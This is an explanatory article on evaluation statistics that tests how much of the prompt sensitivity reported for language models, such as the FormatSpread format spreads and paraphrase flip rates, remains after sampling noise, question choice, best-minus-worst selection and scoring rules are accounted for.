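# How Much Published Prompt Sensitivity in Language Models Survives Accounting for Sampling Noise

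## What prompt-sensitivity studies report and what else could produce the same numbers

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to answer or score differently on a test when someone changes the wording or layout of a question without changing what it asks. Here, a *wording* is one of several versions of a prompt meant to ask the same thing. The versions may be paraphrases, or they may differ only in the instructions around the question or in punctuation and spacing. Prompt sensitivity matters to people who rank models by test scores and to people who want to say what a model believes.

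*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known figure, accuracy differences of up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats for the open model LLaMA-2-13B. Some part of any such difference would also appear if the experimenters kept the format and reran the test, drew other questions, or marked the answers by another method. The figure alone therefore doesn't show how much the model's competence depends on formatting. Estimating that requires reasoning about probabilities, so it helps to start with where a model's answers come from.

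### How a model produces an answer

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. For the prompt "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine? Answer yes or no", the model might assign a probability of 60% to "yes" and 40% to "no". The user sees only the chosen word, not the probabilities. A *run* is a single generation of an answer to one exact prompt.

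*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, as the tutorial site Real Python explains. A temperature of 1 leaves the 60–40 split unchanged, 0.5 sharpens it to about 69–31, and 2 flattens it to about 55–45. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature zero" has come to mean *greedy decoding*, or taking the most probable token at every step. A *seed* is a number that fixes the random draws. In an example from Cohere's developer documentation page *predictable outputs*, two requests to "say a random word" with seed 45 both return "onomatopoeia".

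Greedy decoding removes most of the chance in a model's output, though many prompt-sensitivity studies use it on the assumption that it removes all of it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The responses differed because a server groups requests that arrive together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding. When the researchers forced a fixed order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

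Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Yuan et al. (2025) found that this variation is worst in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can change everything that follows. According to Real Python, Anthropic's API no longer allows temperature zero on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, and rejects any value other than 1.0.

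Greedy decoding reduces noise, but it also changes what the experimenter measures. A model that leans 60–40 towards the right answer is right 60% of the time when it samples and every time when it decodes greedily. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a true/false example from the evaluation researcher Evan Miller in which moving from temperature one to temperature zero raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. This happens, for instance, if the model's probability of being right is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions. The average probability is then 2/3, but it is above one half on three quarters of the questions, and greedy decoding gets all of those right.

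### From answers to a score

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers. A *scoring rule* assigns each output a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is incorrect, and the benchmark score, or accuracy, is the average of these values. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of 70%.

There are several ways to score an answer. A program may look for the expected string at the start of the output, or it may ignore the output and check whether the model gave the right option a higher probability than the other options. A second language model may instead read the answer and judge whether it means the same as the reference. These methods can give the same answer different scores.

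Each score of one or zero depends on the model's probability of getting that question right, and estimating that probability from a single run is like estimating a coin's bias from one toss. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, call this the latent correctness probability and estimate it from 20 runs per question. Most prompt-sensitivity studies use one run for each wording of a question.

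### Swings over a benchmark and flips on single questions

Published results come in two kinds. One is a change in accuracy over the whole benchmark, often summarised as the *spread*, which is the accuracy of the best wording minus the accuracy of the worst. The other is the *flip rate*, the share of questions whose answer, or whose correctness, differs between two wordings. The spread and the flip rate can be very different, as two invented models on a 100-question benchmark show.

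| | Right under both wordings | Right under A only | Right under B only | Wrong under both | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Spread | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 40% |
| Model 2 | 62 | 8 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 62% | 8 points | 8% |

The spread subtracts the questions a model answers correctly only under one wording from those it answers correctly only under the other, so flips in opposite directions cancel out, whereas the flip rate counts them all. Model 1 would therefore look perfectly robust and Model 2 fragile in a study of spread, but Model 2 would look more robust in a study of flips. When a flip means a change in correctness, the difference in accuracy between two wordings can never exceed the flip rate, but it can be zero even when the flip rate is high.

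Real models behave like Model 1. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the result for each question's original wording with the majority result over its paraphrases. GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, changed by half a point, while 16.5% of the questions changed label. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they put long stretches of meaningless text before a question instead of rewording it. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro did not change, but the probability of a correct answer shifted by 4.3 points on the average question, after a correction for chance.

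A flip rate can include changes that don't affect whether the answer is right. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the same comparison gives GPT-3.5 a flip rate of 21.8%. But the model was right on only 9.1% of the questions in their original wording and on 6.8% by majority over the paraphrases, so at most 15.9% of the questions can have changed between right and not right. The other flips, at least 5.9% of the questions, must have been between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which the grading treats as separate labels. It is debatable whether a model is inconsistent about a fact if it guesses wrongly under one wording and declines to guess under another.

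### The claims to judge

The claims about whole benchmarks start with the 76-point figure from Sclar and colleagues. According to *Same Question, Different Answers*, *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 set of templated school mathematics problems, reports that minor symbolic changes or irrelevant clauses can cause large variance in performance. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that meaning-preserving changes lower average performance by up to about 21% and account for up to half of the variation in a model's results.

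*Same Question, Different Answers* reports that paraphrasing changes the label on up to 23% of questions, while accuracy typically moves by 0 to 5 points. A later paper by the same group, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), adds that different wordings disagree more often than repeated runs of one wording do.

By contrast, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring rules that mark correct answers wrong.

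The 76-point figure and the *GSM-Symbolic* result concern models from before 2025. They can show how a measurement method behaves, but they are weak evidence about any model now in use. The seven models Hua and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025. *Brittlebench* covers GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are more recent but no longer the newest.

### Six things that can produce a swing

A measured change in score or answer between prompts can come from a real wording effect, run-to-run noise, the choice of questions, picking out the highest and lowest scores, the scoring rule, or a rewording that changed the question. Several of these usually operate at once.

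Prompt-sensitivity studies look for *wording effects*, which are changes in the probabilities of a model's answers caused by a change in wording. For example, a model might say "yes" in 90 of 100 runs to "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" but in 40 of 100 to "Does the Danube exceed the Rhine in length?" The two questions ask the same thing, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

*Run-to-run noise* is variation among answers to the identical prompt. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its expected score is 60, with a standard deviation of about 5 questions for a single run. It could therefore score 57 on one run and 64 on another by chance alone. If the two runs had used different wordings that didn't affect accuracy, the same seven-point gap could be reported as prompt sensitivity. Individual answers would vary even more than the total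 score, with about 48 of the 100 questions changing from right to wrong or back between the two runs.

A benchmark holds only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and the resulting uncertainty is *question-sampling error*. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no run-to-run noise. Of 100 true/false questions, one model gets 50 right and another gets 52, and each would give the same answers every time. A different draw of 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5, so the lead of 2 means very little. The same problem affects comparisons between two wordings of a prompt. If one wording helps on questions about rivers and the other on questions about mountains, a benchmark with a few extra river questions will favor the first. Wang notes that this error doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the particular questions on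 the benchmark. If an answer to one of those questions flips between wordings, the flip is real regardless of what other questions could have been asked. But a claim that one wording is better in general has to account for question-sampling error.

Selecting the extremes inflates the spread in particular. If ten people each toss a fair coin 100 times, the luckiest will typically get about 15 more heads than the unluckiest, though all ten coins are the same. Subtracting the worst score from the best across ten prompt wordings likewise picks up a gap due to chance, and the expected gap grows with every wording added. Testing the wordings on the same questions shrinks this gap where the model's answers are stable, but does not eliminate it.

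The scoring rule can turn a change in style into a change in measured accuracy. If the reference answer is "New York City" and a reworded prompt leads the model to write "NYC", a program that compares strings will mark it wrong, even though the model understands the question as well as before. The change in style may still matter to anyone who feeds model output into other software.

Finally, the rewording may have changed the question. "Is it safe to take two of these tablets?" and "Is it usual to take two of these tablets?" look like paraphrases, but a careful pharmacist could answer them differently. The change can be less obvious in research prompts. *When Stability Fails* (2026) studied language models that select genes from experimental data, using two prompts that asked for a ranked list of 20 genes from the same candidates. For some models, the two lists barely overlapped. But the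 prompts differed slightly in emphasis, and the paper acknowledges that the models may have been responding to a different instruction about what to prioritise, in which case a competent assistant should produce a different list.

### What it means for a result to survive

A reported sensitivity *survives* if the probabilities of the model's answers differ between wordings by more than the other five sources explain. A large sensitivity may survive only in part, at a smaller size than reported.

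*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* reports that when Qwen-3 8B answered TruthfulQA questions under different wordings, two answers to the same question disagreed in correctness 17.2% of the time. When the wording was identical, two answers disagreed 6.6% of the time. More than a third of the disagreement would therefore have occurred without any rewording. The other 10.6 percentage points may be an effect of wording, provided that the scoring and the paraphrases are sound.

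The definition uses probabilities rather than answers because people draw conclusions about models' beliefs from prompt sensitivity. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare entities, starts from the principle that a perfect world model would behave identically under logically equivalent phrasings. That is reasonable, but "identical behaviour" can mean giving the same word every time or having the same probabilities, and only the second is a fair standard for a model that is unsure.

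Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time under every wording of a question. If two wordings are each asked once, the answers will differ in 48% of cases (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). They will differ just as often if one wording is asked twice, so the disagreement comes from sampling and not from the wording. A user may rightly find this model unreliable, but it would be a mistake to call its beliefs inconsistent, because its probability of answering "yes" is the same for every wording. A model does have inconsistent beliefs if it answers "yes" 95% of the time to one phrasing and "no" 95% of the time to an equivalent one. Its answers to the two phrasings differ in about 90% of cases, while repeated answers to either phrasing differ in under 10%.

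Greedy decoding can make a small wording effect look large. If the probability of "yes" is 51% under one wording and 49% under another, with "no" taking the rest, greedy decoding returns "yes" for the first and "no" for the second nearly every time. Reruns will usually reproduce the flip, even though the wording changed the probability by only two points and the model was almost evenly split in both cases.

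There is evidence that many flips happen on questions where the model is nearly undecided, though it comes from manipulations related to paraphrase rather than from paraphrase itself. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, reordered the options of multiple-choice questions for 41 open models. The flips concentrated on questions where the two leading options had been close in probability. When a question that flipped was compared with one that did not, the flipped question had the narrower gap about 85% of the time in the median case. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that irrelevant text tended to produce larger changes on questions where a model was more uncertain. The raw correlation was strong, but it fell to 0.21 once they measured uncertainty and change in separate runs, so some of the apparent link was shared noise. Indecision seems to explain much of the flipping,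 but not all of it. In *When Stability Fails*, each gene-ranking prompt gave highly stable lists from run to run, yet for some models the lists from different prompts still disagreed.

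## Checking an accuracy swing against the number of questions and wordings

Most prompt-sensitivity papers report how many questions and how many wordings they tested. A reader can use those two numbers and one assumption to estimate how large a swing chance would produce. This requires no model runs, so it is a natural first check on a published result. The estimate accounts for the choice of questions, the noise in single answers and the practice of reporting the best and worst of many wordings. It cannot detect a bad scoring rule or a rewording that changed the question.

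### The precision of a single score

The *standard error* of a score is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. For a model with accuracy p on N independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/N). If a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 66% to 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

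Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this formula by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a large, unseen pool. The true accuracy is then the model's average over the whole pool. On this view, the formula already includes both question-sampling error and run-to-run noise, because each score of one or zero depends on which question was drawn and how the model happened to answer it.

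The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Reading-comprehension benchmarks often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times larger. A study of wordings that uses such a benchmark therefore has less information than it would from the same number of independent questions.

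### Comparing two wordings on the same questions

Suppose a model scores 70% with wording A and 67% with wording B on the same 500 questions. A question that is hard under one wording is usually hard under the other, so much of the luck in the draw of questions affects both scores equally and cancels when we subtract them. The standard error of the difference is therefore smaller than the 2.9 points we would get if each wording were tested on a separate set of 500 questions, in which case a 3-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

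A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference on each question. The difference is zero whenever the two wordings are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements add uncertainty. If f is the flip rate, counting only changes in correctness, the standard error of the difference is about √(f/N). (The exact formula subtracts the squared gap from f, which hardly matters when the gap is small.)

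If f is 0.15 in the example, the wordings disagree on 75 of the 500 questions, and the standard error is √(0.15/500), or 1.7 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 points, so the data are compatible with no difference. With 640 questions, the same gap and the same f would just reach the usual 5% threshold.

McNemar's test checks the same thing by treating each disagreement as a coin toss. To produce a 3-point gap, wording A must have been right in 45 of the 75 disagreements and wording B in the other 30. If neither wording were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. Seventy-five fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 45–30 about one time in ten. That probability is the test's *p-value*, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Wang shows that this test, the paired standard error and the bootstrap (which redraws the questions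 at random many times) all give essentially the same answer.

*AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well recent models judge the urgency of medical cases, presenting 527 cases both as direct questions and as conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.3% on the questions and 72.7% on the conversations, with a p-value below 0.001. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was 2.7 points, with a p-value of 0.23, so it could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% on both, but its McNemar result implies that correctness changed on about 18% of the cases, with the changes cancelling out. Turning a question into a conversation is a bigger change than a paraphrase, so these gaps are not evidence about wording alone, but they show roughly what size of gap the McNemar test can distinguish from chance with about 500 questions.

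The formulas above are less reliable for small tests because they assume that errors follow a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem (CLT) guarantees only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the CLT contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious at extreme scores. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though its accuracy were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for this model would run from 84% to 100%.

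In a paired comparison, the number of disagreements matters more than the number of questions. Suppose two wordings disagree on only 10 of 500 questions, with one wording correct on 8 of those and the other on 2. The normal approximation to McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06, but the exact test gives 0.11. The exact test is easy to run, so there is little reason to use the approximation when disagreements are few.

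### Asking each question more than once

Miller recommends paired comparisons whenever two scores come from the same questions, and averaging several answers to each question. Averaging helps more when more of the noise comes from random variation between answers to the same question. If a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, averaging two answers per question instead of using one cuts the variance of its score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

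Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Greedy decoding sometimes shifts the expected score, and it can also increase the variance between questions, which further runs can't reduce. In the same true/false example, it triples that variance from 1/12 to 1/4.

Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a study needs. With illustrative but reasonable values, a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. With 198 questions, the smallest difference it could detect with that reliability is 13.2 points if each question is answered once, or 7.5 points if each is answered ten times. A wording study with 200 questions and one run per wording therefore provides little evidence for or against swings of a few points, and finding no difference is only weak evidence of robustness.

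Wang measured these quantities on real benchmarks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to reach the 5% threshold if the analyst ignores the pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. On most benchmarks, run-to-run noise in the difference between two models was larger than question-sampling error. Prompt studies mostly use one run per wording, so they leave the larger part of the noise in place.

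Wang points out that averaging over enough runs makes even a one-point difference on every question statistically significant. A significant wording effect may therefore be too small to matter.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb that the paired standard error of the difference between two models roughly equals the ordinary standard error of one of them. This means f is about p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for models that are right 70% of the time and 0.25 for models that are right half the time. Wang compared different models, not different wordings given to one model, so the rule is only an indirect guide here. But the *AcuityBench* intervals imply similar values, about 0.18 for GPT-5.4, 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.33 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When a paper doesn't report f, 0.2 is a reasonable starting guess.

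### When the choice of questions doesn't matter

A claim about only the questions on the test has no question-sampling error, as in Wang's example of a driving theory exam with a published list of questions. If a model answers deterministically and gets 15 more of 500 questions right with wording A than with wording B, then A is 3 points better on those 500 questions, and the difference needs no error bar. If the model samples its answers, run-to-run noise remains, but √(f/N) overstates it because it also includes the variation from drawing different questions.

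Most papers make claims that extend beyond the questions they tested, such as "The model does better with format A" or "accuracy on reading tasks depends on formatting." A sample of questions can be badly misleading about such claims. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, began with 900 paired results in which one method led another by about 1.5 points. It then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions, keeping all the answers the same. The sign of the effect reversed in about a third of the subsets, and the middle 95% of the estimates covered a range of 10.5 points.

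### How the spread grows with the number of wordings

The calculations so far apply to two wordings chosen in advance. A spread, the gap between the best and worst of many wordings, also includes the luck of picking those two after seeing the results.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose every wording has the same accuracy over the whole pool of questions, and any two wordings disagree on a share f of them. The difference between their scores on N sampled questions then has variance f/N. Each wording contributes half of this variance, so the sampling noise specific to one wording has a standard deviation of √(f/2N). The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is this standard deviation times a constant that depends on the number of wordings. For normally distributed scores, the constant is 1.13 for two wordings, 3.08 for ten, about 5.8 for 320 and about 6.1 for 500.

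With f at 0.2 and 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is 1 point, so ten equally good wordings will show a spread of about 3 points. With 250 questions, the standard deviation is 2 points, and 500 equally good wordings will show a spread of about 12 points. The table gives the expected spread, in points, for other values of f. The values of f are assumptions, since most papers don't report how often pairs of wordings disagree.

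| Assumed f | 10 wordings, 1,000 questions | 10 wordings, 250 questions | 320 wordings, 1,000 questions | 500 wordings, 250 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 19.2 |

The last row is what one would get from a model that tossed a fair coin for every answer.

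The growth doesn't depend on the scores being normally distributed. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *AgentFairBench* that the expected range of independent scores from any one distribution can't fall as the number of scores rises. Adding a score can widen the gap between the highest and the lowest, but can't narrow it.

They came to this result through their own mistake. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents treat job applicants and others differently according to the race and gender their names suggest. In an early draft, they compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two reruns, found a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial discrimination. The expected ratio with no discrimination is 2.25. A prompt study would make the same error if it compared the spread over ten wordings with the difference between two reruns of one wording,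 because the expected ratio is 2.7 even if wording has no effect. A fair comparison would use the spread over ten reruns of one wording.

Researchers who have the answers to each question don't need to assume a value for f. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, estimated the effect of chance directly when they compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments. They redrew the test questions at random 4,000 times, using the same draw for every prompt to preserve any similarity between prompts. For each redraw, they calculated each prompt's gain over the starting prompt and subtracted its gain on the real test, which left only noise. They then recorded the largest of the 36 results.

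The score was accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst. The best prompt beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points, but chance would give the best of 36 prompts an average lead of 2.7. A reader who saw only the winning prompt would infer an improvement that the data don't support. But on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with the 1.4 expected by chance (p = 0.014).

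### The spread over ten formats in FormatSpread

Sclar and colleagues took 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. In each task, the model picks from a short list of answers. FormatSpread, the tool they built, varies the prompt's layout but not its wording. It changes capital letters, spaces, line breaks, the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", and the numbering style for options. The prompts also contained one or five worked examples, and the researchers kept their choice and order fixed so that they couldn't cause a difference.

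The main experiment used ten sampled formats for each task and treated each dataset as 1,000 questions. The median spread across models and tasks was 7.5 points. Ten equally good formats would give a spread of about 3.1 points if f were 0.2, and 4.9 points even if the answers were coin tosses. The median is therefore well above the spread expected from equally good formats, whatever one assumes about f.

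The published figure of 7.5 points still includes some chance variation. The squares of the real and random differences roughly add, so subtracting the square of the random part gives an estimate of the real part. With f at 0.2, this estimate is √(7.5² − 3.1²), or about 6.8 points. With f at 0.4, it is about 6.1. The typical format effect in these models was therefore probably six or seven points, modestly below the published figure.

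Chance is even less likely to explain the larger spreads. A fifth of the tasks had spreads of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting and at least 9 points in every setting of Falcon, another family of open models. If f is 0.2, chance alone would produce a spread above 4.5 points across ten formats in only about one task in 20, and would be very unlikely to produce 15 points in the same tasks repeatedly.

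The 76-point maximum for LLaMA-2-13B can't be question-sampling error either. For a gap that large on 1,000 questions, the standard error is at most about 2 points, and choosing the largest result from a few hundred combinations of task and setting adds only a few points. People often quote the maximum as though it described the model in general, but it comes from one task and is about ten times the median.

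In one example from the paper, the model had to sort passages by type of stereotype, and deleting the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing among the four types would score about 25% if they were equally common, so a score of 4% suggests that the format made the model consistently prefer a wrong option rather than answer at random. Sclar and colleagues counted the allowed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, so the model didn't have to write its answer in any particular form.

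That scoring method also removes nearly all run-to-run noise, because it samples no answers. For these 1,000 questions per task alone, the published spreads are close to exact and need no correction for chance. The corrected estimates apply to the more interesting claim about how formatting affects accuracy on tasks of this kind.

### Searching hundreds of formats

Sclar and colleagues call the ten-format results a lower bound, because testing more formats would reveal larger spreads. This is true for a fixed list of questions, but the bound is misleading as an estimate of how much formatting matters in general, because adding formats increases the chance part of the spread as well as the real part.

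Their evidence for the growth comes from testing LLaMA-2-7B on 500 formats, with 250 questions each. They estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the spread by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks. Chance accounts for about 1.3 points of that widening on average if f is 0.2. If they had reported the spread over all 500 formats, around 12 points of it could have been due to chance.

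The standard deviation across formats is a better measure here because it doesn't tend to grow with the number of formats. The appendix reports a median of about 4 points over 30 tasks. With 250 questions and f at 0.2, chance contributes 2 points, which leaves √(4² − 2²), or about 3.5 points, for real differences. With f at 0.4, about 2.8 points remain. So most of the variation in this experiment was probably real, though chance would account for half of the variance if f were 0.4.

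GPT-3.5 is a harder case. Sclar and colleagues considered 320 formats per task but limited themselves to 40,000 evaluations (each one question in one format), an average of 125 questions per format. They divided the evaluations unevenly, using Thompson sampling. At each step, the program drew a plausible accuracy for every format, based on that format's results so far, and tested the format with the highest draw on another ten questions. Halfway through, it switched from searching for the best format to searching for the worst, and tested the format with the lowest draw instead.

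This design partly guards against luck, because a format that does well on its first few questions is tested on more, which pulls its score back towards its true accuracy. The formats that end up as best and worst were therefore probably tested on many more than 125 questions. But the appendix, which lists these formats and their accuracies for every task, doesn't give the number of questions used to measure each accuracy.

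How to read the median spread of 6.4 points depends on that missing number. If the extreme formats were tested on all 1,000 questions, the expected range for 320 equally good formats is about 5.8 points with f at 0.2, or 4.1 with f at 0.1. If they were tested on only 125, it is about 16 points with f at 0.2. The median is barely above the range expected from chance in the first case and well below it in the second, so the published data don't show whether GPT-3.5 was sensitive to formatting on a typical task. The spread is also hard to compare with the one from the ten-format experiment, because a search over 320 formats should find a larger spread than a sample of ten even if the models are equally sensitive.

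A quarter of the tasks had spreads of 14.8 points or more, which would be more than chance could explain if the extreme formats had answered several hundred questions each. GPT-3.5's maximum spread of 56 points is also too large to be chance, since even coin-toss answers on 125 questions per format would produce a spread of only about 26 points. The model scored 97% with one format and 41% with another on that task, and the appendix marks the result as involving special Unicode characters for Roman numerals. The researchers couldn't see GPT-3.5's probabilities, so they checked whether its output began with the expected text. A model that typed an ordinary "ii" instead of the single character "ⅱ" could be marked wrong despite having the right answer, so the swing may not reflect any change in how well the model did the task.

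With the same budget, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. With f at 0.2, the median is slightly above the spread expected from chance even if the model answered only 125 questions in every format, and far above it if the model answered most of the 1,000 in the extreme formats. Unlike the GPT-3.5 median, this one very probably reflects a real effect.

### Rankings that reverse

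Sclar and colleagues also tested whether the choice of format could change which of two models looks better. Among cases where one model led by at least 2 points with one format, they counted how often the other model led by at least 2 points with a different format. This happened in 14.1% of cases for LLaMA-2-13B versus LLaMA-2-70B, and 14.0% for LLaMA-2-7B versus Falcon-7B.

A 2-point lead on 1,000 questions isn't always reliable. When f is 0.2, the standard error is 1.4 points, and a lead must be about 2.3 points to be significant in a one-sided McNemar test. The researchers tested the leads in both directions and found that both were significant in 76% of the reversals for the first pair of models and 47% for the second. Multiplying these shares by the original probabilities of a reversal shows that well-supported reversals occur in about 11% and 7% of cases.

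If two models were equally accurate with every format and one led with the first format, a one-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly favour the other with the second format at most about 5% of the time. Chance reversals would be even rarer wherever one model is truly better, so about 5% is the most that chance would produce. The rate for the LLaMA-2 pair is twice that, and the rate for the pair with Falcon is only a little above it. Both rates are uncertain, because they come from 53 tasks and reuse the same ten formats in many combinations. Format-driven reversals did happen between these models, but the evidence that they were common is good for the LLaMA-2 pair and weaker for the pair with Falcon.

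A format's success with one of these models was a poor guide to its success with another. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Measurement error must lower this figure somewhat, because it can reorder formats that are nearly equal, but the effect should be small with 1,000 questions per format.

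### Small changes and "non-monotonic" accuracy

Another claim is that accuracy varies erratically as a prompt's format changes in small steps. To test this, Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, each differing from the last by one small change, such as a different separator. If accuracy varied smoothly, it should often rise twice or fall twice along a chain. They sampled 300 chains for each of 24 tasks and scored every format on 250 questions. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the other tasks.

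Three different numbers in random order are ascending or descending in two of their six possible arrangements, or 33.3% of the time. The paper takes the match as a sign that the space is "highly non-monotonic", but measurement error alone would give the same figure. If the three formats in a chain had identical true accuracy, their measured scores would differ only by chance, so their order would be random.

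With 250 questions, the standard error of the difference between two formats is 2.8 points if f is 0.2 and 2.0 points if f is 0.1. Under the scoring method used for the chains, only 24% of single changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more. So in most chains, at least one of the two steps was probably small enough for noise to determine its direction.

Noise may not be the whole explanation. Sampling noise is less likely to reverse the larger steps, so if accuracy had followed a smooth path through them, the overall figure should have risen above 33.3%. It should also have been higher if each formatting change altered accuracy by a fixed amount regardless of the rest of the format, because two independent changes to different features would then push accuracy in the same direction about half the time. The results are consistent both with formatting choices that interact in complicated ways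 and with many tiny effects obscured by noise, and the published percentages can't separate the two.

Scoring the same chains on a second set of 250 questions would help test whether the irregularities are real. If they are, the three formats should come out in the same order more often than expected by chance. The cause matters less for the practical question Sclar and colleagues had in mind, which was whether one could find a good format by making small changes and keeping those that helped. With 250 questions per format, such a search would often follow noise even if the underlying accuracies were perfectly smooth.

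## Checking answer flips against repeated runs of the same prompt

Testing more questions makes an accuracy gap easier to trust, but it doesn't correct a flip rate that is inflated by chance flips, because those flips never cancel. Using 10,000 questions only measures the same inflated rate more precisely. A *rerun control* addresses this by applying the same measure of change to repeated runs of one unchanged prompt.

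### The flips to expect when wording has no effect

Suppose a model gives answer a with probability pₐ. Two runs both give that answer with probability pₐ², so they disagree with probability 1 − Σpₐ², where the sum covers all possible answers. If three answers have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, two runs disagree 46% of the time (1 − 0.49 − 0.04 − 0.01).

Many papers use a stricter standard and call a question inconsistent unless all its wordings get the same answer. With k runs of one prompt, at least two answers differ with probability 1 − Σpₐᵏ, which rises quickly with k. The table shows this probability for questions with two possible answers.

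| Probability of the usual answer | 2 runs | 5 runs | 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| 95% | 10% | 23% | 46% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% | 72% |
| 80% | 32% | 67% | 93% |

If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, it would give at least one different answer on 46% of questions over 12 wordings, even if the wordings had no effect. A control for this kind of measure needs as many reruns of the same prompt as there were wordings, and a rate from 5 wordings isn't comparable with a rate from 12.

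Real models can often give different answers when the same prompt is rerun. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 50 models, and three of the items happened to appear twice with identical prompts. The two responses matched exactly in only 70.5% of cases.

How often repeated runs disagree also depends on what counts as a change. In *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of how AI agents reuse earlier reasoning, two runs of Qwen3-8B with different decoding seeds gave different final answers 8.1% of the time, but differed in correctness only 2.4% of the time. Many of the changes must have been from one wrong answer to another. A paper that counts how often answers change between prompts therefore needs a control that counts how often they change between repeated runs of the same prompt.

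### Subtracting the disagreement between reruns

Let pₐ and qₐ be the probabilities of answer a under wordings A and B. One run of each wording will disagree with probability 1 − Σpₐqₐ. Two runs of A disagree with probability 1 − Σpₐ², and two runs of B with probability 1 − Σqₐ². Subtracting the average of these two rerun rates from the disagreement between wordings leaves

½Σ(pₐ − qₐ)²,

or half the sum of the squared changes in the answer probabilities. This excess is zero if the wordings have identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

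For example, suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time under wording A and 70% of the time under wording B, and otherwise answers "no". One run of A and one run of B disagree 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). Two runs of A disagree 18% of the time and two runs of B 42%, an average of 30%. Disagreement between the wordings exceeds this average by 4 percentage points.

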